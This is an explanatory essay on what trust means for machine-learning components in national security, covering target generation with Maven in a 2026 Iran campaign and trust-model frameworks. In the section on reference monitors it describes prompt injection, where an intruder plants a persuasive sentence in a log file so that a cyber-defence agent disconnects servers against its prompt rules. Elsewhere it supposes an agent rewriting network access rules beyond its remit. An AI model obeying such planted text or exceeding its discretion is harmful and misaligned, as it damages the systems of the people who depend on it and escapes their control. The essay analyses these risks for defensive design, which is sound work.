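# Trust in machine-learning components of national security systems: what it means and what it would require

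## What a learned component is and where national security uses one

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing down the rules it follows. Engineers collect examples of a task done correctly, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the examples. A *learned component* is a part of a larger system whose behaviour came from such a procedure. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use learned components to search satellite pictures, process foreign languages, draw up lists of targets and defend computer networks. Analysts and commanders have to decide how far to trust a learned component, and because of how it is made, the evidence they can get differs from what they would ask of ordinary software.

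### How training makes a detector

In a hypothetical case, a detector helps an analyst look for mobile missile launchers, heavy trucks that carry a missile to a firing site and drive away afterwards. Satellites photograph a region, ordinary software cuts each photograph into small tiles, and the detector flags the tiles that appear to contain a launcher. The analyst then looks at the flagged tiles and judges what is in them.

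The engineers begin with *training data*, here a large collection of tiles, some with launchers and most without. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes how such images are usually labeled for object recognition. A person draws a box around every object in the image and assigns each object a class. A missing box or a wrong label can make the finished component worse.

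The detector is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns the brightness values of a tile into a score. The score depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*, often millions of them. At first the weights are random, so the scores are worthless. During training, a program runs a tile through the arithmetic, compares the score with the human label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. When further passes stop helping, the engineers freeze the weights. They don't choose any weight individually, and the file that stores the weights has no entry for "launcher".

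A detector might do well on its training tiles by memorising them, so the engineers count its mistakes on a *test set* of labelled tiles that they kept out of training. The National Academies want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own test data, as a check on the people who built the component. If the detector makes too many mistakes, the usual remedy is more training data. Engineers estimate how much more they need by plotting accuracy against the number of training examples.

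The next stage is *deployment*, when the frozen weights go into the working system and are used on unlabelled tiles, perhaps from a different desert or season. Engineers call a mismatch between the training data and the data in use *distribution shift*.

Suppose the launcher detector finds 95% of launchers, it wrongly flags 1% of the tiles that have no launcher, and one tile in 1,000 has a launcher. These figures are invented for illustration.

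### What conventional software offers instead

A written requirement for an aircraft's stall warning fixes the airspeed below which the alarm must sound. An engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out this requirement and to the test that exercises them, a practice called requirements tracing. If the alarm fails, someone finds the faulty line and corrects it. The National Academies list requirements tracing and automated code analysis among the traditional ways of checking software, but doubt that these methods are enough for learned components.

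No one knows how to write down, in terms of pixels, what makes a patch of an image a launcher, which is why the launcher detector is trained. Each component in a conventional design has a written functional specification, but for a learned component, in the National Academies' account, the specification "is a set of training examples". The requirement to find launchers can therefore be traced only to all the detector's weights together and, through them, to the labelled pictures used in training.

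The training examples are always incomplete, because no one can photograph every launcher in every light on every kind of ground. Engineers therefore assume smoothness, meaning that an input that falls between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. This often holds, but a system can also learn something nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for bears. A launcher detector trained only on images of launchers on concrete could learn to rely on the concrete in the same way, and a test set from the same source would not reveal it.

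Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking whether it fits its purpose. Measuring how many launchers the detector finds in a test set is verification. Checking whether it helps an analyst find launchers that an enemy is actively hiding is validation, and a good test score does not establish that it does. The two are harder to separate for a learned component. If the examples are its specification, testing it on more examples of the same kind only shows that it agrees with its examples. Validation still requires checking whether the examples resemble the conditions of the mission.

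### Narrow models and general-purpose ones

Engineers call the finished product of training a model, and the launcher detector is a *narrow* one. It does one thing, and anyone can say what a mistake would be. A *large language model*, such as Anthropic's Claude, is *general-purpose*, meaning that the people who train it do not know what its users will ask of it. It learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. After further training, it will answer questions, summarise reports, write programs and compare plans.

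Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They conclude that testing once and deploying for good no longer works. The contrast is slightly overstated, since the National Academies expect even a narrow detector to need retraining whenever new kinds of object turn up, but generative models do change faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, a deadline that also appears in a presidential memorandum of June. In May the department increased the number of approved suppliers of such models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Test results apply only to the version tested, and the 30-day deadline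 means that versions will be replaced quickly.

A language model becomes an *agent* when software connects it to tools and lets it act in a series of steps, with the result of each step shaping the next. An agent might search a database, open a file it found there and then send a command. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), the military's own toolkits let amateurs build semi-autonomous agents for routine work.

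### The component and the system around it

Here, a *system* is the learned component together with the software, sensors, people and procedures around it. The launcher detector's system includes the satellite, the program that cuts the tiles, the map that links each tile to a place on the ground, and the analyst. One system can contain many learned components. In the typical self-driving car design that the National Academies reproduce, the part that perceives the road contains eight vision components, and their outputs pass to further modules that may also be learned.

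A component's error rate means little on its own. Designers decide how accurate a component has to be by weighing the effort of collecting more data against the effort of catching its mistakes elsewhere in the system. A detector that raises many false alarms may be acceptable if a rested analyst has time to check each one. A system can also cause serious harm even when every learned component in it performs as it did in testing.

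### Image recognition for analysts

Helping people examine images is the oldest of the three uses described here and has the lowest stakes. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. To illustrate the scale, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a CSIS explainer, cites a 2022 statement by an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven's vision models search live video and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

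A false box wastes some of the analyst's time. A missed object is worse, since no one may ever look at that stretch of ground. Still, a person reviews the component's output before it has any consequence, though reviewers tend to defer to the machine.

### Target generation in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of that project. It puts many sources of intelligence on one map, and the yellow boxes are now only one of them. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. CSIS also cites an assessment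 that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. Two days later, General Dan Caine told a press briefing that the campaign had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). CSIS states that the military used Maven to help strike them, and that this was ten times what had been possible before. Official confirmation of Maven's use came in May and covers the whole campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the operation had "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, Breaking Defense reported.

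These are numbers of targets that US forces struck, not targets that software proposed, though accounts of the war often confuse the two. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), the Washington Post's anonymous sources claimed less, saying that during the preparations Maven with Claude produced hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Caine spoke of months and in some cases years of planning against this set of targets, so much of the list probably predated the software's final contribution.

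Claude's role is also in dispute. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and does not recommend targets directly. Both accounts could be true if the sources who spoke of "Maven with Claude" meant the output of the whole system. Anyone deciding whether to trust an entry on a target list has to know which component put it there, and the public record does not establish which one did.

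DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the operation, as saying on 11 March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. It also reports his remark that AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds. On the first day of the operation, an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports Central Command's preliminary finding that intelligence maps did not show the building, once part of a military base, as a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the likelier cause. Defense One's author infers from the same facts that the targeting process was moving too fast for the people who were supposed to check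 it. On either reading, better image recognition would not obviously have helped, because the outdated entry was in a database, which was part of the system but not of any learned component.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Iran war has still not ended. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said the AI-supported systems had largely performed their tasks as programmed, and one added that such systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. This is close to verification without validation, though it would be unfair to blame a targeting tool for the strategy.

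### Agents in cyber defence

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief lists cyber defence among the national security tasks that already involve AI. An agent doing this work could read far more of a network's alerts and activity logs than a human team can follow, and decide which ones point to an intruder. If its owners allow it, the agent can also respond by cutting a computer off from the network or shutting down an account.

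Letting an agent respond to threats makes its errors more serious. A launcher detector's false alarm stays on a screen until an analyst dismisses it, but an agent may act on a false alarm and disconnect a machine that a unit in the field is using before anyone reviews the alarm. Requiring human approval gives up some of the speed that made the agent attractive. An adversary on the same network can also write text that the agent will read. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, the larger risk lies in the infrastructure around the model, which determines what data an AI tool can reach and what it can reveal or do with that access. An agency that gives a language model an administrator's password could therefore face quite different dangers from one that only lets the same model write reports.

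## Trusted, trustworthy and relied upon: three meanings of trust

An agency that gives a language model an administrator's password has made the model a *trusted component* of its network, even if everyone who works there doubts the model's judgement. Security engineers use the word this way, but in ordinary English, trusting something means thinking well of it. Psychologists and philosophers have their own definitions. An official who calls a targeting tool "trusted" may mean that its failure would be a disaster, that its operators are happy to depend on it, or that it deserves to be depended on. A tool can easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others.

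### Trust as exposure

In security engineering, a component is *trusted* if its failure can break the *security policy*, the rules that the system has to enforce. A component is *trustworthy* if it won't fail or, more realistically, if it will behave as claimed under the stated conditions. An intelligence officer with a security clearance who sells codes to a foreign service is trusted, because the secrecy of the codes depends on him, but he is not trustworthy.

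Trust in this sense depends on how engineers have put a system together, and less of it is better. With the invented figures for the launcher detector, it misses 5 of the 100 launchers in 100,000 tiles and raises 999 false alarms. The analyst can check and dismiss the false alarms, but nobody opens the tiles that contain the 5 missed launchers. The agency is therefore much more exposed to the detector's misses than to its false alarms. Suppose the agency adds a radar satellite whose detections also go to the analyst. A launcher now goes unexamined only if both sensors miss it, so the agency relies less on the detector, even though the detector is no more accurate than before.

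The idea goes back to the protection of classified files on shared computers. *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), usually known as the Orange Book, required designers to put everything that protection depends on into a *trusted computing base* and keep that base as simple as possible, so that nobody would need to trust the rest. Simplicity mattered because the more code the base contains, the harder it is to be confident that it enforces the rules in all circumstances. By that reasoning, a model with millions of weights that no engineer chose is a poor candidate for the base.

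The Orange Book doesn't use the word consistently, though. Its glossary defines a trusted computer system as one with enough safeguards to handle several levels of classified information at once, which is closer to "trustworthy". It also treats anyone with a clearance as having been found trustworthy, which would include the officer who sells codes.

### Zero trust

*Zero trust*, an approach to network security, takes its name from the engineers' sense of the word. Older networks had a guarded boundary, but a program inside it could reach a great deal. In a zero-trust network, software checks who is making each request, from which device, and whether they may have that file or give that command, even when the request comes from inside the network. Users and programs get only the access their tasks require. The Orange Book already called this *least privilege* and recommended it to limit the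 damage from accidents, errors and unauthorised use. The name is an exaggeration, because the software that approves the requests is itself a trusted component.

These checks don't establish whether a model's output is right. Suppose a cyber-defence agent mistakes a routine backup for data theft and sends a request to disconnect the server. The request goes through because the agent's identity is genuine, it runs on an approved machine, and its owners have given it permission to disconnect that server. Tight permissions might prevent the agent from disconnecting a hundred other servers, but they don't make its diagnosis more accurate. An agency with an excellent zero-trust network may still not know how often the agent's diagnoses are wrong.

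### Trust as an attitude

Researchers in psychology and management use "trust" for a state of mind. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. They are willing to take a risk, which is different from taking one.

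This willingness depends on how a person judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an employee's technical analysis but not let them call an important customer. *Benevolence* is wanting to do the person good, apart from any selfish profit motive. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable, unlike in engineering, where a file has integrity if nobody has tampered with it. A person can misjudge any of the three. People also differ in how readily they trust before they have any information, so two analysts may trust the same detector to different degrees on the same evidence.

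Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes employees who bring him bad news is predictable, and that is why they don't trust him with it.

*The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) applies this account to machine learning, along with a fourth quality, predictability, that later researchers had added. It also words trust more carefully, as A trusting B to do X when Z pertains. Ability applies easily to a launcher detector. An analyst can trust it to find launchers in clear daylight images but not in hazy ones. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply. Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties whom the person perceives as acting with a will of their own, and few analysts see a detector that way, though they could sensibly ask about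 the benevolence of the company that trained it.

### Reliance and betrayal

Philosophers have worried more about how trust differs from mere reliance. People rely on a chair to hold them and on the weather not to turn suddenly cold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers of trust deny that this is trust, even though the chair could give way.

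Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the usual starting point, describes trusting people as relying on their good will and not only on their habits, fears or wish for profit. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular routine to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may keep relying on the same shop without trusting it, because they have nowhere else to go.

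Baier wrote that those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Later philosophers mostly kept "betrayed" and dropped "let down", as *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out, and this made trust seem more dramatic than she intended.

She also treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple, and paints it, has exceeded that discretion even if she meant well. This part of the account fits software agents well. An agent told to remove an intruder might also rewrite the network's access rules because it classed them as weak, and its owners could similarly object that it had exceeded its discretion.

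### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The philosopher Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people can only rely on AI, not trust it. In Baier's terms, his argument is that trust means relying on another's good will, and a learned component has no will because training only adjusted its weights to fit examples. On this view, the component can disappoint the people who depend on it but cannot betray them. An analyst may still expect a machine to perform well and choose to depend on it, but Ryan counts this as reliance because it involves no question of motive or responsibility. He adds that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

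*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) takes the opposite view. It points out that people attribute intentions to AI models and feel betrayed when the models fail, and concludes that "reliance" is the wrong word for this attitude. This is a weak reply to Ryan, who need not deny that people have the attitude. They may still be mistaken to have it, as they may be when they get angry at a printer.

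The second premise is easier to challenge. It's safe to assume for a launcher detector, but someone might dispute it for a language model trained to behave like a helpful assistant. Jacovi and Miller don't make this objection, since they hold that an automated system by definition has no real intent.

Ryan seems to be right about trust in Baier's sense, at least for narrow models, but his conclusion changes little for a security agency, which still has to find out how the component behaves and what its failure would do. His point about responsibility is more useful. If a supplier conceals what went into the training data, the supplier has betrayed the agency, and the agency's complaint should be with the supplier, not the model. Jacovi and Miller partly agree, since they class trust that rests on the developer as trust between people, by proxy.

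### Trust in a stated contract

They also define trust in AI without reference to good will. All such trust, they argue, is trust that some *contract* will hold, where a contract is a statement of what the model is supposed to do, and people who discuss trust have to make the contract explicit. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can meet it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does, which means that someone who sees no risk is not trusting the model.

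The value of stating the contract is clearest for a model that seems useless. Suppose, adapting an example of theirs, that a model sorts pictures of ships into warships and merchant vessels and is right half the time, no better than chance. Then someone discovers that it is right on 90% of the daylight pictures and 10% of the night pictures, which are equal in number. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but an analyst can now trust it on daylight pictures and distrust it on night ones. Without that distrust, the analyst could not safely use the model at all.

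Jacovi and Miller call trust *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust. They imagine a user who believes in a model because it has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good models often go together, since both cost money, but this user's trust is unwarranted because making the model worse would not change it. They link warranted trust to what the researchers Lee and See call calibrated trust.

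The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, make the model better or worse, and measure again. In an exercise, analysts might accept 90% of the launcher detector's reports that an area is empty. The organisers then replace the detector, which finds 95% of launchers, with a version that finds 60%. If the analysts still accept 90% of these reports, little of their trust came from the detector's performance.

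I would expect many analysts to fail this test through no fault of their own.

When a detector misses a launcher, nothing appears on the screen, so analysts cannot tell from the screen that it has begun to miss more of them. They can adjust their trust only if somebody tests the new version and tells them the result. Jacovi and Miller call this kind of trust *extrinsic* because it rests on the model's observed performance rather than on an understanding of how it reasons. It is in effect trust in the evaluation, and it requires test cases that resemble those the model will process in use.

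### Justified confidence

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up, mostly avoided the argument over trust by using another term. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of its final report, says that agencies must develop and field AI systems with *justified confidence*. The commissioners took the phrase from an international engineering standard, which defines *assurance* as grounds for justified confidence. People need these grounds before they depend on a system, and they need stronger grounds the more they depend on it.

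That last condition connects two of the senses of trust. Security engineers use "trust" to mean something close to dependence, so the more trusted a component is, the better the evidence must be that it is trustworthy. The commissioners left those in charge of a system to work out how much confidence is enough in the circumstances, rather than setting a threshold.

Justified confidence differs from warranted trust because it concerns the grounds for a claim. An agency that tested a detector carefully could have good grounds for confidence in it and still be wrong. The word "justified" can also mislead because it has another meaning. Jacovi and Miller report that sociologists call trust between people justified if the other party did not betray it. By that standard, nobody can know whether trust is justified until afterwards, so it can't help an official decide whether to field a system.

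### Hard cases

Suppose the launcher detector has learned to detect concrete, and for a month every launcher in the region happens to be parked on concrete and little else is. Its flags are then correct by luck. The detector can meet a contract that covers only launchers on concrete in that region, but not one that covers launchers wherever they park. Even after a month of good results, the agency has no justified confidence in the wider claim.

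An analyst can also be right by luck, trusting a good detector because it has an attractive interface. Jacovi and Miller count this trust as unwarranted even if the detector never fails. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The practical danger is that the analyst would keep trusting the detector after an update made it worse.

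Everyone depends on the program that cuts satellite photographs into tiles, though nobody decided to trust it. If it drops a strip from the edge of each photograph, no one will find the launchers there. Analysts who have never thought about the program don't trust it in the psychological sense, since they recognise no risk. Mayer and colleagues, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, call this state *confidence*, as when someone leaves home each morning without considering whether to carry a weapon. (The commissioners' justified confidence is nearly the reverse, since it requires people to examine the risk.) Other users know the risk but have no alternative, which is why, as Toreini and colleagues note, people may use an AI service they don't fully trust. To a security engineer, the tile-cutting program is a trusted component in all these cases. To list everything it depends on, an agency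 therefore has to ask what would happen if each component failed, because asking people what they trust will miss some components.

Finally, an agency may distrust a source that has never been wrong. Suppose a translation model from a company in a rival state has translated 500 test documents without an error. The agency could rely on it as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks, without assuming any good will. Unlike Kant, though, the company might have a reason to fail on the day it matters. If the contract is to translate ordinary documents, the record is good evidence and distrust looks unwarranted. The record is weak evidence if the contract also requires accuracy when an error would help the rival state, since perhaps the company had nothing to gain from an error in any of the 500 documents. The agency could reasonably use the model to sort foreign newspapers but not to translate intercepted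 military orders.

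## What a trust model has to state

An agency could reasonably use the rival state's translation model for newspapers but not for intercepted orders, because the two uses differ in who gains from a mistake and how much harm it does. A *trust model* is a written statement of who relies on which component and version, for what behaviour, under what conditions, against which adversary, on what evidence, and with what consequences if they are wrong. Jacovi and Miller's contract covers the behaviour and, if it is worded carefully, the conditions. Most of the other parts come from computer security, where engineers have had to justify their dependence on particular components since the early 1970s.

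### The reference monitor

When Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, the Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Testers' failure to break in showed only that those testers hadn't found a way. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file and permits only what the rules allow. It has to be tamper-proof, always invoked so that no route to a file bypasses it, and small enough for people to analyse completely. The monitor and whatever it depends on make up the trusted computing base, which the Orange Book later told designers to keep simple.

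Most parts of a trust model follow from these requirements. To make a mechanism tamper-proof, engineers have to identify the adversary, meaning who might tamper with it and what they can reach. They also have to specify the version, because the protection covers one particular copy. To show that the monitor is always invoked, they have to list the conditions under which a program could reach a file. The rules the monitor enforces are the required behaviour, and the analysis of the monitor is the evidence. Anderson had less need to discuss who relied on the monitor and the consequences of failure, because it always did the same job of protecting classified files. A launcher detector may serve an analyst, a commander and another program at once, so its trust model also has to state who relies on it and what would happen if it failed.

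### Why a neural network makes a poor monitor

A large neural network clearly fails the requirement to be small enough to analyse. Modern operating systems run to millions of lines, and nobody has analysed those completely either, but an engineer can pick a line and work out what it does. A single weight in a language model means almost nothing apart from the others, so people can't analyse the model piece by piece as they would a long program.

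Tamper-proofing is partly achievable. An agency can protect a file of weights as securely as any other file. However, developers often give a language model its rules in the *prompt*, the text it processes before it answers. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of the security of software agents, points out that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control. The data can therefore override the rule, however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained. If a cyber-defence agent's prompt forbids it to disconnect servers, an intruder might get it to disconnect them anyway by leaving a persuasive sentence in a log file, without touching the weights.

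Whether a monitor is always invoked depends on the software around it. Engineers could send every request through a second language model that approves or refuses it. The second model would then always be invoked, but as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, it would still receive text that the agent controls.

*Kairos* (2026), a design for confining agents, therefore leaves the model out of the trusted computing base. It encloses the agent, including its model, tools and memory, so that the agent can affect the outside world only through a few fixed channels. A monitor on these channels releases or refuses each effect, and no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. This holds however the agent behaves, provided the monitor and the host computer work correctly. The design also assumes that the company supplying the model isn't colluding with the attacker. That makes the company trusted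 in the engineers' sense, although *Kairos* does not list it as part of the base.

Like zero trust, confinement doesn't make a component's answers correct. A monitor could catch a launcher that the launcher detector missed only if it could find launchers itself, and then it would probably be another learned component. An agency that depends on the answers still needs a trust model for the component that produces them.

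### Filling in the parts

The analyst relies on the launcher detector's flags to save time, but a commander who hears that a valley is clear relies on the absence of flags. In the invented example, the detector misses 5% of launchers and one tile in 1,000 has one, so about one unflagged tile in 20,000 contains a launcher. If the detector's errors are independent, 400 unflagged tiles have a 2% chance of hiding at least one. If the enemy favours this valley, so that one tile in 100 there has a launcher, the chance rises to about 18% with the same error rates. The conditions in a trust model therefore have to include how common launchers are, as well as the light, the weather and the satellite.

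The version should include the file of weights, the chosen threshold above which a tile's score raises a flag, and the release of the program that cuts the tiles. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers and produces more false alarms, even when the weights stay the same.

The behaviour has to be specific enough that the component could fail to show it, such as "flags at least 95% of launchers" rather than "supports the analyst". The agency also needs to write down what the adversary can do, because throwing a net over a truck poses a different problem from editing the training pictures. If the agency assumes no adversary, it should write that down too, because somebody may later use the detector where there is one. The harm an error could cause determines how much evidence is enough.

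### The four definitions in the 2026 memorandum

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security, requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Section 6 defines *reliability* as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and *robustness* as its ability to maintain "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives, and *controllability* is the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed.

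A launcher detector that consistently finds 95% of launchers in clear desert images is reliable under those conditions. If it still finds 85% in snow, which it wasn't designed for, it is fairly robust. Steerability matters more for an agent than for a detector. For example, an agent that defends a hospital's network is steerable if its owners can get it to prioritize keeping the network running over catching intruders. It is controllable if they can see that it has disconnected the wrong machine and correct the mistake.

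None of the definitions contains a threshold. Read literally, they count a detector that finds 10% of launchers in every season as robust, because it maintains a level of performance. An agent that can disconnect a server in a second counts as controllable even if its owners need a week to undo the damage. It isn't clear what anyone would measure for steerability, since "internal behavior" could mean the arithmetic inside the model or what the model tends to do.

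The definitions don't mention an adversary either. Elsewhere in the memorandum the White House lists adversarial attacks among the causes of AI incidents, but its definition of robustness doesn't distinguish a sandstorm from an enemy with camouflage nets. A sandstorm degrades whichever pictures it covers, while an enemy can experiment until he finds the kind of net that works best against the detector. The detector's average performance in ordinary bad weather may therefore greatly overstate how well it will do against him.

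The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises the memorandum's requirement as fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Neither document gives a measure for these properties, so an engineer who had only these two documents would not know which test results should keep a system out of the field. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability", and he may well be right about the emphasis. The memorandum leaves standard test methods to defence and intelligence officials, and it would be unreasonable to expect a president to set a miss rate for every detector in the armed forces.

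The list of properties also needs two additions. The first is *correctness*, whether the component's outputs are right according to a specification. Reliability means performing "as required", so it depends on someone having stated the requirement properly. The detector that learned to find concrete could look reliable for months even though the agency had asked it to match the wrong thing.

The other addition is *integrity*, which means that the component in use is the one the agency examined, and that nobody has altered it or its training data without authority. The White House includes integrity among the properties that testing must assure, and requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can materially modify a system without federal approval, but Section 6 does not define the word. Integrity belongs with the other properties because the evidence for all of them depends on it. If someone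 replaces a detector's weights file after the tests, the results no longer apply to the detector in use.

### Sandia's maturity model

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, have tried to turn such properties into ratings. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates an AI system from level 1 to level 4 on each of five dimensions, for a particular user and task. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps the user; at level 2, someone has taken basic steps; at level 3, the work is systematic; and at level 4, it is comprehensive and covers how people and the AI perform together. A system reaches a level only if it meets every criterion for that level.

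Two systems illustrate the trust model. One is ChatGPT, running GPT-4, which answers nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks whether countries comply with non-proliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which pick out the arrival of earthquake waves in ground sensor recordings for an analyst studying earthquakes in Italy.

| Dimension | Main requirements for level 3 | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
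|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Systematic evaluation on the task itself, with an estimate of uncertainty | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness quantification | Systematic measurement along several dimensions; users know when not to use the system | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | Users have an approximate but faithful idea of how the system works; developers study its mechanism systematically | 1 | 2 |
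| Safety and security | Tested safeguards against misuse; only trusted parties see inputs and outputs; known training data | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Established usability tests, full documentation and training | 3 | 1 |

ChatGPT gets only a 2 for performance because its known results come from general science questions and it gives the user no measure of uncertainty. Steinmetz and colleagues could find just one public set of nuclear questions, with 100 items. ChatGPT gets a 1 for transparency because OpenAI keeps the weights private, though its ability to explain its answers afterwards would count towards level 2. For security, users have to rely on OpenAI's own account of its test results, and their questions go to the company's computers.

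PhaseNet gets a 3 for performance because researchers measured its performance on Italian data and estimated the uncertainty. It finds 80% of the wave arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points. Researchers have also identified some of its biases, but nobody has measured its robustness. Level 2 requires both, so PhaseNet gets a 1 for bias and robustness.

A high rating for performance means that people know how well the system performs, even if it performs badly. PhaseNet received a 3 although it missed a fifth of the arrivals. A detector that careful tests had shown to be no better than chance could in principle receive a 4, so it would be a serious mistake to read a 4 as a recommendation. The rating is still sensible if the aim is to help users calibrate their trust, because someone who knows that a detector is useless will ignore it.

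Adding up the ratings would be a mistake too. ChatGPT's total is 10 and PhaseNet's is 8, but the ratings concern different tasks, and a total would let ChatGPT's easy interface offset the lack of tests on nuclear questions. Steinmetz and colleagues don't propose a total. They admit that some of the criteria are subjective, and they offer the ratings to start a conversation between developers and users about what a task needs. Used that way, the model supplies several parts of a trust model, because people have to name the user, the system and the task, and can see where evidence is missing. Users still have to decide how serious an error would be, and therefore what level is high enough.

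### The intelligence analysts' scorecard

American intelligence agencies already have nine standards for analytic reports written by people, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposed applying them to machine outputs too. A report should describe the quality of its sources, express its uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives, and be relevant to the customer. It should also argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, be accurate, and use visuals where they help.

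Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the standards into a checklist for rating a system on each one from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They filled it in for three prototypes, using earlier reports of how people had used them. One prototype, which matches chat messages to vehicles and people in surveillance video, got a 0 on the standard for alternatives because it offers none. They still considered this adequate because its users work in real time and have little chance to weigh options. WATCHMAN, a tool for searching and combining years of documents and images, got a 3 on seven standards and a 2 on the other two.

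The accuracy scores are the weakest part. The chat-matching tool got a 3 because users can check its accuracy by eye, and WATCHMAN got a 2 because it provides some narratives based on several kinds of intelligence. Neither justification includes an error rate. A human analyst's report can meet the accuracy standard with a clear judgement that later proves right, but for a tool that makes thousands of judgements, an agency needs to know how many are wrong. Still, Blasch and colleagues suggest that a new user who sees mostly ratings like WATCHMAN's "could reasonably trust that the tool would meet their needs" if the ratings are properly certified.

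In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested whether systems designed to score well do better in use. They built two versions of a program that compares the photograph on an identity document with a live one. The high-scoring version displayed its confidence, warned of expired documents and offered details about its training data. The low-scoring version gave only a verdict of "same" or "different". Seventy-three airport security officers used each version and judged 80 pairs of faces.

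Officers with the high-scoring version rated it better on all nine standards and trusted it more on one of two questionnaires (4.62 against 4.18). They spent two seconds longer on each pair than the other group. Their accuracy was 77%, against 75%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.097). Both versions used the same face-matching algorithm, which was right on about 60% of the 40 difficult pairs and over 95% of the 40 easy ones. At those rates, the algorithm alone would have scored about 78%, so neither group did better than if it had always accepted the algorithm's answer.

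The researchers also gave 23 intelligence analysts one of two versions of a document-summarising program and asked them to uncover a fictional terrorist plot. Analysts with the high-scoring version wrote slightly worse reports on average, but with so few people the difference may be due to chance.

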